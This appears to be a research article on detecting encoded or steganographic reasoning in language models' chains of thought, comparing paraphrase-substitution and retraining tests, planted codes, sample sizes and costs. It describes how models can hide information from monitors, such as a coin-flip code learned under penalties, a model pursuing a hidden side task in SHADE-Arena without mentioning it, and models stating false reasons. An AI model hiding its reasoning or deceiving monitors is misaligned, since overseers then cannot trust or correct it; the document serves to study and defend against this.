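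The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible. This shows that a hidden influence can be spread over a whole trace, but it isn't evidence of a code, because the model could have been following the ordinary meaning of biased arguments. If a code were spread out in the same way, rewording one or two sentences would hardly change the answer, and the tester would have to reword long stretches to find it.

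### Evidence about the model in use

Despite these difficulties, the substitution test has an advantage over retraining because it examines the model that people actually use. If that model has learned to write parity into its lists and read it back later, paraphrasing interferes with the habit directly. A commenter on Anthropic's post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this point, arguing that it would be even better evidence if the original model kept its accuracy while another model paraphrased each chunk of its reasoning.

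Unchanged accuracy is more convincing evidence against encoded reasoning because unfamiliar wording, interruptions and lost content would normally lower it. If the questions require written reasoning, and the tester has also ruled out that the model copied the answer or started its reasoning afresh, the main alternative explanations are that the code survived the paraphrase or that the paraphraser repaired mistakes in the trace.

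A developer can also run the substitution test on the final version of a model, whereas Anthropic's published retraining runs used earlier snapshots. The questions do not need known answers, because the tester can compare the model's decision after paraphrasing with its original one. The test can therefore cover the traces that matter most to an overseer, such as those in which a model decided whether to carry out a harmful request.

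## What does kept or lost accuracy show in the retraining test?

A model passes the retraining test when a copy of its base model trained only on paraphrased traces solves about as many new questions as a copy trained on the originals. The first copy therefore reached that accuracy without whatever the paraphraser removed. If the paraphrases mean what they appear to mean, readable reasoning is enough to reach it.

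Kept accuracy shows that readable reasoning is enough to answer the questions. But an overseer wants to know whether the original model used a code, and it may have used one it didn't need. Similarly, watching a boy add in his head doesn't show whether his sister uses her fingers, even if she could add without them. Concluding that the original model used no code takes a further argument, which could fail in several ways.

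### Codes the model could do without

Suppose the model that stores parity in its list style could also have recomputed the parity when needed. Reinforcement learning might have reinforced the lists because they were slightly more reliable. A copy trained on paraphrases gets no help from lists, so it learns to recompute the parity. Both copies then score the same, even though the original model has a working code.

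A commenter on Anthropic's post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised a more general version of this. Some words in a trace might serve a slightly different function from the one a reader would assume, and a copy of the model trained on paraphrases might keep or reinvent that function if it helped predict the rest of the text. Roger agreed that the boundary would not be clean, but he thought such subtleties mattered much less than whether a model can have thoughts independent of the apparent meaning of its trace.

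That seems reasonable for a code that saves one easy calculation, since it would not let a model plan anything in secret. But a model that has learned to write and read bits in its lists might use that skill elsewhere, even if its maths score doesn't depend on it. Passing the test puts a limit on how much of the model's accuracy could come from a code, but is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

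Roger also suggests that a code might help a model learn and then become unnecessary. Early in reinforcement learning, a model rarely solves the hardest problems, so it gets little reward to learn from. If a code lets it solve a few more, the rewarded traces will also contain good visible habits, such as trying a small case first, and training will strengthen those too. The paraphraser removes the code but keeps the habits, which the copy then learns from finished examples. Roger compares this to running reinforcement learning on the large model DeepSeek-V3 and distilling the result into a small model, which seems to take fewer samples than running reinforcement learning on the small model directly.

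He replies that a pass would still be surprising, because the code would have to be useful enough to help the original model learn, but not so useful that the copy loses accuracy without it. This is convincing for a code that carries information about the problem at hand. If the bullets encoded which of two cases to pursue, the paraphrased traces would show the model choosing the right case for no visible reason, and a copy facing a new problem would have to guess. The reply is less convincing for a code that mainly helped the model explore. Reinforcement learning also wouldn't necessarily remove a code that had stopped being useful, so the original model might still have it.

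The copy might also learn a renamed version of the code if Roger's standardising and randomising did not go far enough. This is a more serious problem because the copy's accuracy would then partly depend on a code, which would undermine even the direct finding that readable reasoning is enough.

### Three scores instead of two

The comparison between the two copies can mislead without the original model's own score. Call the original model's accuracy $A_M$, the accuracy of the copy trained on original traces $A_O$, and the accuracy of the copy trained on paraphrases $A_P$. Then

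$$A_M - A_P = (A_M - A_O) + (A_O - A_P)$$

$A_M - A_O$ is the accuracy the copy lost by imitating the traces instead of going through the original training, and $A_O - A_P$ is the additional effect of paraphrasing. A tester needs all three scores to separate these effects, as these invented results show.

| Original model | Copy trained on originals | Copy trained on paraphrases | Likely meaning |
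|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 82% | Readable reasoning accounts for nearly all of the accuracy |
| 85% | 65% | 64% | Both copies missed something, which might include a code |
| 85% | 83% | 70% | The original wording helped, through a code or because it was easier to imitate |
| 85% | 65% | 72% | The paraphrases were easier to imitate, which could hide the loss of a code |

The copies scored 65% and 64%, about 20 points below the original model. If a code was responsible for 15 of those points and neither copy learned it, the copies would still get these same scores. A tester who saw only the copies' scores might therefore report a pass despite the code.

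With scores of 85%, 83% and 82%, this worry mostly disappears. Even without the removed wording, the copy trained on paraphrases is only three points below the original model, so it doesn't matter much whether the other copy learned a code. A small difference between the original model and the copy trained on paraphrases is therefore better evidence than a small difference between the two copies.

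In Roger's run, the first two scores were close, so he ruled out the possibility that his copies had trained too briefly to learn a code.

### How much training does a code take to learn?

The fine-tuning experiments by Schulz and colleagues show that a copy could easily fail to learn a code. They trained six models on text with hidden values correctly encoded in it, and counted the training steps until a model encoded 95% of the values correctly on test examples. In one task, the models had to keep a running total modulo 3 while writing an answer to an unrelated maths problem.

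| Model | Steps to learn messaging | Steps to learn steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned in 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned in 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned in 2,000 |

Schulz and colleagues tried five models on the shell game. Three learned to reason steganographically, which took them 2.4 to 4.6 times as many steps as learning messaging did. Every model learned openly illegible reasoning in fewer than 200 steps.

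These models had an easier task in one respect than the copies in a retraining test, because Schulz and colleagues trained them only on the tokens that carried the hidden values. A retrained copy learns to predict every token of a long trace, and the few that carry a code have little influence on its training. But the copy doesn't have to disguise its reasoning as work on another topic. A code that stores a fact about the same maths problem might be closer in difficulty to messaging.

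The test's sensitivity also depends on the kind of code. *StegoBench*, a benchmark of 18 methods for hiding information in text, reports that fine-tuning works when a model can encode the information through local word choices. Fine-tuning is much less reliable for methods that depend on the structure of the text, and larger models often do no better than smaller ones. So a retraining test is probably more sensitive to a code in synonyms than to one in the layout of a whole trace, and even a copy trained from a strong base model may not learn the code.

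The same difficulty makes it less likely that the original model has such a code. As Schulz and colleagues point out, a model fine-tuned on correct examples doesn't have to discover the code itself. A model that needs thousands of worked examples to learn a skill will probably struggle to find it by trial and error. The exception is again their knapsack task, where fine-tuning was much faster.

### Roger's estimate of seven points

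Roger used the accuracy gap between the two copies to estimate how much encoded reasoning could have contributed. Suppose a code adds $E$ percentage points of accuracy and the paraphraser destroys a share $d$ of it. If the lost accuracy is proportional to the destroyed share, the gap between the copies is $g = dE$, and therefore

$$E = \frac{g}{d}$$

With a gap of about 1.4 points and an assumed share of 20%, the estimated contribution of encoded reasoning is 7 points. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so this would be at most about a seventh of the gain. Roger did not find this very frightening, but said in the comments under Anthropic's post that a gap of about 5 points on a new model would concern him a lot. By the same calculation, a 5-point gap would mean a contribution of 25 points, or half of the gain.

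The calculation also multiplies sampling error by five. Roger put the standard error of each score at about one point. If the errors were independent, a measured gap of 1.4 points would be compatible with a true gap of just over 4, and the estimate could be as high as 21. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because Roger tested the copies on the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. If, for instance, the copies disagreed on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.8 points. The true gap could then be about 3 points and the estimate about 15, so seven is closer to a central estimate than to an upper limit.

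The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed 20%, which Roger did not measure and meant to be cautious. The estimate would be 2.8 points if the paraphraser had destroyed half of the code, and 28 points if it had destroyed only 5%.

Whether accuracy falls in proportion depends on how the code works. For example, a paraphraser might give 20% of lists a randomly chosen style, which matches the original half the time. In each invented case, the code raises accuracy from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 100%.

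| How the model uses its lists | Accuracy lost | Roger's estimate | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one list once | 10 points | 50 points | 50 points |
| Stores the same bit in five lists and goes by the majority | 0.9 points | 4 points | 50 points |
| Writes ten lists, computing each value from the one before | 45 points | 223 points | 50 points |

The estimate is exactly right for the single list. When the model repeats the bit, the estimate is far too low, because the majority usually survives. When the model computes each value from the one before, an error in any list carries forward, and nearly all of the benefit disappears. The estimate is then far too high. (These figures assume that the reader keeps its original rule. A retrained copy might find another way to get the value, which would make the loss smaller in all three cases.)

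The chain of ten lists is the most relevant case for a model that carries out a long hidden plan. When Schulz and colleagues corrupted one hidden value in their successfully trained models, none recovered the correct sequence beyond the first three or four values. Some carried the error forward, while others produced values that fitted neither the correct sequence nor the corrupted one. Roger's estimate is therefore probably cautious for this kind of hidden reasoning, but it could be much too optimistic for a few facts that a model stores repeatedly.

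Comparing the 7 points to the 50 can also mislead, because a seventh of the accuracy gain does not necessarily correspond to a seventh of the reasoning. Roger noted that a very small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the gain.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Hint Tuning*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which normally writes much shorter answers than a reasoning model, longer and longer opening portions of traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On competition maths, the instruct model could solve problems with only 11.9% of the tokens. But on 68% to 75% of the problems, a longer portion could turn a success back into a failure.

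The 11.9% is probably too low, because Fan and colleagues looked for the shortest portion that led to a correct answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky. But accuracy clearly doesn't increase steadily with the amount of reasoning. If the first eighth of a trace produced 43 of the 50 points, the other seven eighths would add only 7, and all of it could be encoded without exceeding Roger's estimate.

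Roger was unsure how much this weakened his argument. He cared most about whether a model could reason without revealing anything about the topic, and a model that has to write its most important steps in plain language reveals something about it.

### What a drop in accuracy could mean

If the copy trained on paraphrases scores clearly lower, the paraphrasing may have removed a code, damaged the reasoning or introduced an unfamiliar style. Style alone can have a large effect.

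Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small base models on human-written solutions and on paraphrases of them by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. They told the paraphraser to keep the solutions correct and not to add details. The table gives the highest accuracy on MATH and MBPP (a set of short programming problems) that each model reached during training.

| Base model | Test | Trained on human-written solutions | Trained on paraphrases |
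|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 30% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28% | 46% |

Rewording the human-written solutions changed accuracy by 3 to 18 points, although there is no reason to think those solutions contained a hidden code. Four of the five differences are at least as large as the 5-point gap that would have greatly concerned Roger.

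Chandra and colleagues attribute the improvement to familiarity, since models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Their direct evidence is weak. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873 after paraphrasing. The larger model may also have made some steps clearer despite its instructions. Solutions written by people are probably less familiar to a model than one model's paraphrase of another's text, so the effect on Claude traces could well be smaller.

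Paraphrasing improved the results in these experiments, but in a retraining test it could raise or lower accuracy. The original traces come from a descendant of the base model, so rewording might make them less familiar to the base model, although Roger's instruction to use very common formatting might make them more familiar. If losing a code lowered accuracy by 4 points and the easier style raised it by 4, the tester would see no difference.

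Researchers can check for a style effect by measuring how well the base model predicts each set of traces before training. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, the initial training loss was 0.86 on human-written solutions and 0.57 on correct solutions from the larger model. A similar difference between original and paraphrased traces would suggest that style was affecting the result. This check would not detect damaged reasoning, though. Solutions full of invented formulas had an initial loss of 0.59, so the model predicted them almost as well as the correct ones.

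The tester can also train both copies on more traces. If the paraphrased style is just harder to learn, the accuracy gap between the copies should shrink. A gap caused by a lost code should be more persistent, because additional paraphrases can't restore information that the paraphraser always removes. A persistent gap wouldn't rule out damaged reasoning either, because training on more damaged text doesn't repair the reasoning in it.

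Roger's chunked paraphrases are an example of an accuracy loss with no clear cause. He first reported that they worsened results, especially for small models, then corrected this to a slight loss after a reader questioned it. He still thought the loss was probably real because it recurred across several base models.

### Did the copy learn from the content?

Kept accuracy doesn't prove that the copy learned each step in the traces. Chandra and colleagues also trained models only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemma-2-2B then reached 40%, compared with 38% after training on solutions with correct answers and 29% on human-written ones. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B, in the same order, were 59%, 58% and 39%.

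Fine-tuning may therefore work partly by bringing out abilities the base model already has. It may teach the model to write out its steps in a helpful format, with the details of any one trace mattering less. The two copies in a retraining test could then score the same because neither depended much on those details. This would weaken the inference that the original model's accuracy came from the steps it stated, although the finding that the copy can do well with readable text would still hold.

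A solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly good reasoning, which makes the wrong-answer results less surprising. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with correct answers.

They also mixed completely flawed solutions into a set with correct answers. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the set, 14% at half and 8% when every solution was flawed. Before this training, the model scored 12%, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. The content of the traces clearly matters, but a retrained copy can tolerate some bad ones. A paraphraser that garbled a few percent of them might hardly change the result.

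A correct answer doesn't show that the retrained copy wrote a reasoning trace. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned small reasoning models on chemistry answers without traces. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing complete traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

This is less likely to happen in a retraining test, where the training data contains full traces and the questions are hard to answer without them. The copy that Roger trained on empty traces did badly on MATH, so the other copies can't have simply stopped reasoning. But training on full traces doesn't always teach a model to finish them. After Twist and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on traces from GPT-5-mini, it wrote a complete trace for only 22% of GSM8K questions.

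Testers should therefore report how often each copy completes its trace, and how accurate it is when it does. In one of Twist and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-8B answered 80% of GSM8K questions correctly overall, but 98% of those where it completed its trace. A copy that has learned to keep writing "This is wrong. Let's try something different" might run out of space before it answers. Its score would then be lower for a reason unrelated to a missing code, and the completion rate would help to show this.

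### Why test on maths?

Roger chose maths because it is the main area where written reasoning makes a large difference, and he found surprisingly few such areas. He also thought a code was likely to develop in maths, because AI companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on maths and programming, and English is an inefficient way to record a calculation. A model might therefore gain from a denser system even if nobody penalised it for readable reasoning. Anthropic's concern was that a model could learn encoded reasoning this way and later use it to plan something harmful. Roger believes his results mostly refute the view that even mild limits on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning, but he agreed that it would be interesting to repeat the experiment with a smaller reasoning budget.

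But a model usually has no reason to hide its reasoning when solving a maths problem. A pass on maths is therefore evidence that the model did not develop a code to save space, but much weaker evidence about whether it would develop one to avoid a monitor. In the comments, Roger agreed that it would have been more interesting to test a model trained against a strong monitor of its reasoning while also being rewarded for results.

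Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how some Claude models were accidentally trained under a weak form of this pressure. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the system that calculated its reward. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had understated the problem when it reported that fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes were exposed. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

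Exposure means the reward could have depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. It doesn't show that the model learned to hide anything. In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such training mostly affects how willing a model is to write down thoughts it could manage without writing, and that it has less effect on the model's ability to do hard reasoning invisibly. A retraining test would probably miss a change in willingness, because it measures accuracy on problems where the model needs its trace.

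The test on Mythos Preview also used maths traces, but most of the accidental exposure seems to have been on other kinds of task. According to a description quoted in a reader's comment under the post, the error affected only graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments. If the model had learned to disguise its reasoning about office tasks, it might still not have done so on a competition problem.

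Programming might be a better compromise. Written reasoning helps with programming too, and a model can have something to hide, such as a plan to pass the tests without solving the task. Schulz and colleagues also warn that transcripts of models doing practical work are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, which could carry hidden values as the knapsack packings did. A tester could collect traces from programming runs in which a monitor had influenced the reward, then retrain copies of the model on the originals and on paraphrases. The paraphraser would have to rename variables consistently within each program without breaking it, and choose the new names independently of the old ones.

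## Can the two designs be combined, and what would both still miss?

A developer can run both tests on the same model and interpret the results together. This helps because performance can drop for reasons other than encoded reasoning, and those reasons partly differ between the tests. When paraphrased reasoning is swapped in, the finished model may do worse because it has to continue from unfamiliar text. Retraining avoids this problem because the retrained copy writes its whole trace itself, but it introduces another, since the paraphrased style may be hard to learn.

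In the table, a pass means any drop in accuracy is smaller than a margin the tester chose in advance, and a fail means the drop is larger than the controls can explain.

| Substitution test | Retraining test | Likeliest readings | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model gains little from anything the paraphraser removes, or the paraphraser left a code in place | Plant a code in a similar model and check that the same paraphraser exposes it |
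| Fail | Pass | Foreign text disturbed the model, it uses a code it could do without, or the paraphraser renamed a code | Change one feature of the text at a time and see whether the answers follow |
| Pass | Fail | The paraphrases were damaged or hard to imitate, or the finished model rebuilt its code after the cut | Compare how well the base model predicts each set of traces, then reword every new chunk in the substitution test |
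| Fail | Fail | The model needs a code, or the paraphraser damaged the reasoning | Put traces from a model without a code through the same paraphraser |

Two failures or two passes are weaker evidence than they look if both tests used the same paraphraser. A paraphraser that damages the reasoning will lower accuracy in both tests, and one that keeps a code will keep it in both. Using a different paraphraser for each test makes the results more independent.

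Some mixed results will also be due to chance. Suppose a model relies on a code, and each test has an 80% probability of detecting it. If the errors are independent, both tests detect the code 64% of the time and only one does 32% of the time. When the tests disagree, it makes sense to repeat one before looking for a deeper explanation.

### When only the substitution test fails

Suppose a model scores 85% normally and 84% when it continues from its own reasoning in the substitution test's format. It scores 78% when it continues from a paraphrase instead. Copies retrained on the original traces score 83%, and copies retrained on the paraphrased traces score 82%.

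A copy trained on the paraphrases did well, so badly damaged reasoning is an unlikely cause of the drop. The most innocent explanation is that the finished model handles unfamiliar text poorly. But it may also have learned to store parity in its lists while the copy learned to recompute it, in which case changing the lists would lower only the finished model's performance. A paraphraser that consistently swapped bullets and numbers would produce the same results even if the code was essential.

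The copy trained on paraphrases in the retraining test can also serve as a control for the swapping test, since it should have no code unless it learned a renamed one. A tester can have a different paraphraser reword that copy's traces partway through and measure how much accuracy it loses. If it also loses about six points, the finished model's drop probably comes from having to continue from text it didn't write, rather than from losing a code. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning can change how well a model copes with such text, and the copy has only been fine-tuned.

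A tester can also change one kind of feature at a time. Napa and colleagues instructed their paraphraser to keep the formatting, including whitespace, as close to the original as possible, so it would change synonyms but leave a list code alone. A paraphraser with the opposite instructions would change the layout and keep every word. If nearly all of the drop comes from changing the layout, it is hard to explain as the model generally doing worse with text it didn't write. The layout could still help the model in an ordinary way, though, such as by keeping a calculation tidy.

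The most convincing evidence of encoded reasoning would be errors in a predictable direction. If the tester swaps bulleted and numbered lists without changing a word, and the model then treats even quantities as odd, it must be using the list format as a code. If the swap only disrupted the model's reasoning, the errors would be mixed. This test only works once the tester has a particular code in mind.

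To check for renaming, the tester can retrain another copy on traces reworded by several paraphrasers, with one chosen at random for each trace. A copy can't learn a consistent reversed rule if the rule keeps changing. If its accuracy falls well below 82%, the earlier copy may have been using a renamed code, although the drop could also occur because the mixture of styles is harder to learn.

### Training a model to expect the paraphraser

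Another approach is to make paraphrased text familiar to the model before the substitution test. In the comments under his post for Anthropic, Fabien Roger proposed two ways to do this. Both start by cutting each trace into chunks of several paragraphs.

In his first proposal, the experimenter paraphrases a random number of chunks from the start of each trace. A six-chunk trace might have three paraphrased chunks followed by three originals. The experimenter tags each chunk as paraphrased or original, then trains a copy of the base model on these mixed traces.

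When the copy solves new problems, it writes one chunk in its usual style and stops at the closing tag. A paraphraser rewords the chunk, the reworded version replaces the original in the context, and the copy writes the next one. This arrangement appeared thousands of times in the copy's training, so neither the tags nor the paraphrased text should disrupt it. The copy was also trained to return to its usual style after a paraphrased chunk, which should stop its wording from drifting towards the paraphraser's.

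If some training traces contain no paraphrased chunks, the experimenter can run the same copy of the model with the paraphraser switched off. The copy will have seen both kinds of trace in training, so the difference between the two conditions is a much cleaner measure of what the paraphraser removes.

However, this design brings back most of the problems of retraining. It tests a copy, which may not have learned the original model's code or may have learned a renamed version of it. The copy has also practiced solving problems after the paraphraser has erased earlier wording, so it may have learned to recompute the information that wording stored. Roger noted that the design had roughly the same drawbacks as his original experiment, and he was unsure whether it would be valuable.

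Roger's other proposal trains the copy only to write in tagged chunks and doesn't paraphrase them until the test. This keeps the tags themselves from lowering performance, which spoiled his exploratory run. The copy also gets no practice at working around missing information. But the paraphrased text is again unfamiliar, so a drop in performance could still have a harmless cause. Roger thought it would be slightly worrying in itself if a model needed text exactly like its own.

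The second proposal might work better on the finished model than on a copy of the base model. Briefly fine-tuning the finished model on its own tagged traces would teach it the format without changing its wording, and therefore probably without changing any code. The original retraining test can't start from the finished model because the code would probably survive, but here the experimenter wants it to survive. The result would apply to a model very close to the one people use.

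Both proposals leave the chunk length open. The model can write a code and use it within one chunk before the paraphraser sees it, so long chunks leave room for a lot of encoded reasoning. Short chunks leave less room but give the paraphraser fragments, such as a single equation, that it can hardly reword. Roger suggested stopping at each large paragraph but thought it was difficult to find those places cleanly without training the model to mark them.

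A commenter under the same post proposed going further by training Claude to solve problems while a paraphraser keeps intervening. If the accuracy penalty disappeared after a little of this training, the model might have adapted to the interruptions, stopped needing a code, or learned a code that survives paraphrasing.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses the risk that training with a paraphraser rewards any code the paraphraser happens to keep. Such training also encourages readable reasoning, because a model loses accuracy if its reasoning drifts into a format the paraphraser can't follow. To avoid rewarding such codes, the roadmap suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If accuracy holds up, that provides some confidence that the deployed model isn't using encoded reasoning. If training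 without a paraphraser does lead to encoded reasoning, a developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first would not survive the second.

Nobody appears to have published results from either of Roger's hybrids. Anthropic repeated his original retraining procedure in its later system cards. Researchers who ran substitution tests on open models, such as von Recum and colleagues, did not first train the models to expect interruptions.

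### Calibrating the tests on a planted code

We can't judge how strong the evidence from a pass is without knowing how often the test would detect a real code. We can measure this directly by running both tests on a model with a planted code, as Liu and colleagues did for their own score. Running them on a control model that trained for as long on plain traces would also show how often they raise a false alarm.

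Models that developed a code under pressure would be a more realistic choice than models that learned one from examples. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, by Skaf and colleagues, describes a candidate. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to track a coin. The prompt gives the coin's first side and whether each later flip landed on the same side as before, and the model has to name the final side.

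Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but penalised certain words in the trace. The penalty was

$$p = 1 - e^{-0.075n}$$

where $n$ is a weighted count of forbidden strings. One "Heads" cost about 0.07, and ten cost about 0.53, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format. The researchers introduced the penalties in stages, starting with "Heads" and "Tails" and later adding "Head", "Tail", "H" and "T". They left the first few steps free of penalties because a model that could already do the task seemed to find a code more easily. They also penalised very short responses so that the model couldn't avoid the forbidden words by writing almost nothing.

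In one successful run, the model learned to write "R" for heads and "L" for tails. Other runs produced different pairs of letters. To check that the model relied on the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the beginning of the trace themselves for 320 prompts and let the model continue.

| Text placed at the start of the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
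| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |

A fixed letter is right for about half of the prompts. When it is wrong, a model that builds on it will get every later state wrong too, so accuracy should fall to about 50%, and it fell nearly that far. The "- Flip 1:" row is a good control because it shows that inserting text alone did no harm. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of a working code than a drop after paraphrasing, because the experimenters changed one letter and the answers changed accordingly.

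But the code is an easy case. "R" and "L" appear exactly where "Heads" and "Tails" would, so anyone who compares a few lines of the trace with the prompt can work out what the letters mean. The only monitor the model had to evade was a program searching for fixed strings. Schulz and colleagues point out that the reasoning stays legible, and don't count it as reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

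Because the code is open, it is also awkward for calibrating a paraphraser, as were the sea creatures that Liu and colleagues used. A careful paraphraser might keep the "R" in "Flip 3: R", and both tests would then pass despite the code. If the paraphraser always writes "right" instead, the retrained copy can learn the new word just as easily.

A few detections on this model would therefore show only that the tests meet a minimum standard. The next step would be to try a list code in maths traces, with the same kind of check, and then codes in synonyms and in free choices such as the knapsack packings. Each code should come in versions that add different amounts of accuracy, so that the tester learns the smallest contribution the test can detect.

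A model with a planted code would also let researchers measure how much of the code a paraphraser destroys. Roger's estimate of seven points assumed that his destroyed 20% of any code. Suppose a planted code adds 10 points of accuracy, and the copies retrained on original and paraphrased traces differ by 6. The paraphraser has then destroyed about 60% of the code's value. If a code in Claude behaved the same way, a gap of 1.4 points would mean that the code contributed about 2.3 points. That assumption may not hold, because a planted code may be easier to remove than one that a model finds for itself.

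Researchers can use planted codes to improve a paraphraser as well as test it. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser on traces from a model with a planted code. The paraphraser earned reward when its version of a trace was about equally useful to a reader that knows the code and one that doesn't. It lost reward when the reader that knows the code did worse with the paraphrase than with the original trace. This penalty discouraged the paraphraser from making the two readers equal by destroying useful content.

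The paraphraser could in principle satisfy both conditions by writing the hidden information out in plain words, since both readers could then use it. This would be very useful to a monitor, but the model would pass a substitution or retraining test because its accuracy wouldn't drop. The tester would therefore also have to compare the original and paraphrased traces. *Conceptual Steganography* reports that a paraphraser that knows the encoding strategy can remove much of a code carried by patterns of reasoning, but a tester looking for an unknown code can't give the paraphraser that knowledge.

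### How many questions does a small difference need?

With 1,500 questions per model and accuracies near 86%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the true gap is one point, a test of this size has only about a 12% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ between two accuracies near $p$, the number of independent questions for each model has to be about

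$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With $p = 0.86$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 19,000 questions per model. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions.

The tester can manage with fewer by giving both models the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, so the important quantity is the share $D$ on which they disagree:

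$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| True gap | Different questions for each model | Same questions, models disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 760 | 310 |
| 2 points | 4,700 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 19,000 | 7,800 |

So a run with 1,500 shared questions could detect the 5-point gap that would have greatly concerned Roger, but detecting a one-point gap would take several times as many. Taking more samples per question reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the error from using few questions. If the true effect of paraphrasing varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error with 30 questions is at least 1.8 points, however many times each model answers them.

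The retraining test has another source of noise, which adding questions won't remove. Two copies trained on the same traces can differ in accuracy because training has random elements, such as the order of the examples. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single copies has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Training three copies on each set of traces would reduce this to about 0.8 points. It would also reduce the risk of missing a code because one copy happened not to learn it. Only one of the three final coin-flip runs by Skaf and colleagues converged within six hours.

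### Access and cost

Outsiders are mostly limited to open models for both tests. Retraining also requires that the developer has released the base model.

The substitution test needs no training, but it can still take a lot of compute. With 1,500 questions, traces of 5,000 tokens and cuts at five evenly spaced points in each trace, the paraphraser has to reword about 19 million tokens. The model writes roughly as many to finish its reasoning, and as many again for the baseline that continues from unchanged text. In a retraining test with 10,000 such traces, the paraphraser rewords 50 million tokens, at least two copies of the model train on about 50 million each, and three models have to answer the questions.

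The cost affects which models developers test, and it is why Anthropic used earlier snapshots. Unlike several earlier cards, its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has no section heading for encoded content, but that doesn't establish whether Anthropic ran the test.

Calibrating on small models costs much less. Skaf and colleagues rented two H200 processors for $7.98 an hour, so three coin-flip runs of six hours each cost about $144. Paraphrasing the traces and retraining copies of a 3-billion-parameter model would add to this, but a university group could afford it. It is harder to show that what works on a 3-billion-parameter model also works on a frontier model.

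A developer could sensibly run substitution tests often during training, with an early checkpoint for comparison, and reserve retraining for drops that the controls can't explain and for a final check before release. The final check matters even when every earlier result looks clean, because substitution tests miss some codes, such as those the finished model can rebuild after the cut.

### What rewording cannot reveal

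Both tests look for information in the text of a trace, so they can't detect a motive that the model never writes down. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Mythos Preview that the likely absence of encoded reasoning "does not imply Claude Mythos Preview always verbalizes monitoring-relevant information".

The same card gives an example from SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which Anthropic tells a model to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the side task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt. Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task, which Anthropic says explains the model's advantage at large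 reasoning budgets.

A paraphrase of such a trace would describe the main task in different words, and the model would probably behave as before. The success rate is low, and Anthropic had instructed the model to be stealthy, so the result isn't evidence that the model would do this unasked. But it shows that a model can sometimes leave a goal out of its reasoning and still pursue it.

A model can also write down a reason that isn't the real one. A commenter on Roger's post imagined a model that is strongly drawn to some answer and reluctant to discuss why. It might comply with a harmful request and say it did so to be helpful. A paraphraser preserves the ordinary meaning of this explanation, and the model still reaches the same answer. A copy retrained on many such traces could learn the same excuses. The commenter thought giving false reasons would come easily to language models, because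 they learn from what people write, and people often write one reason while acting on another.

Computation inside the network is a harder problem for long tasks. A model can work something out internally during the forward passes over a trace without expressing any of it in the words. Paraphrasing changes the words but usually leaves about as many tokens, so the model still has the same opportunity to compute. The length limits that Liu and colleagues and Roger set for their paraphrases help prevent lost content, but they also preserve any benefit the model gets from extra tokens.

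Roger's control, in which a copy counted to 3,000 before answering, suggested that this benefit was small for the models he tested, but it may have grown since. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* argues, based on later results from Redwood Research, that Lanham and colleagues' null results from paraphrasing reasoning and from replacing it with filler might not hold for current frontier models.

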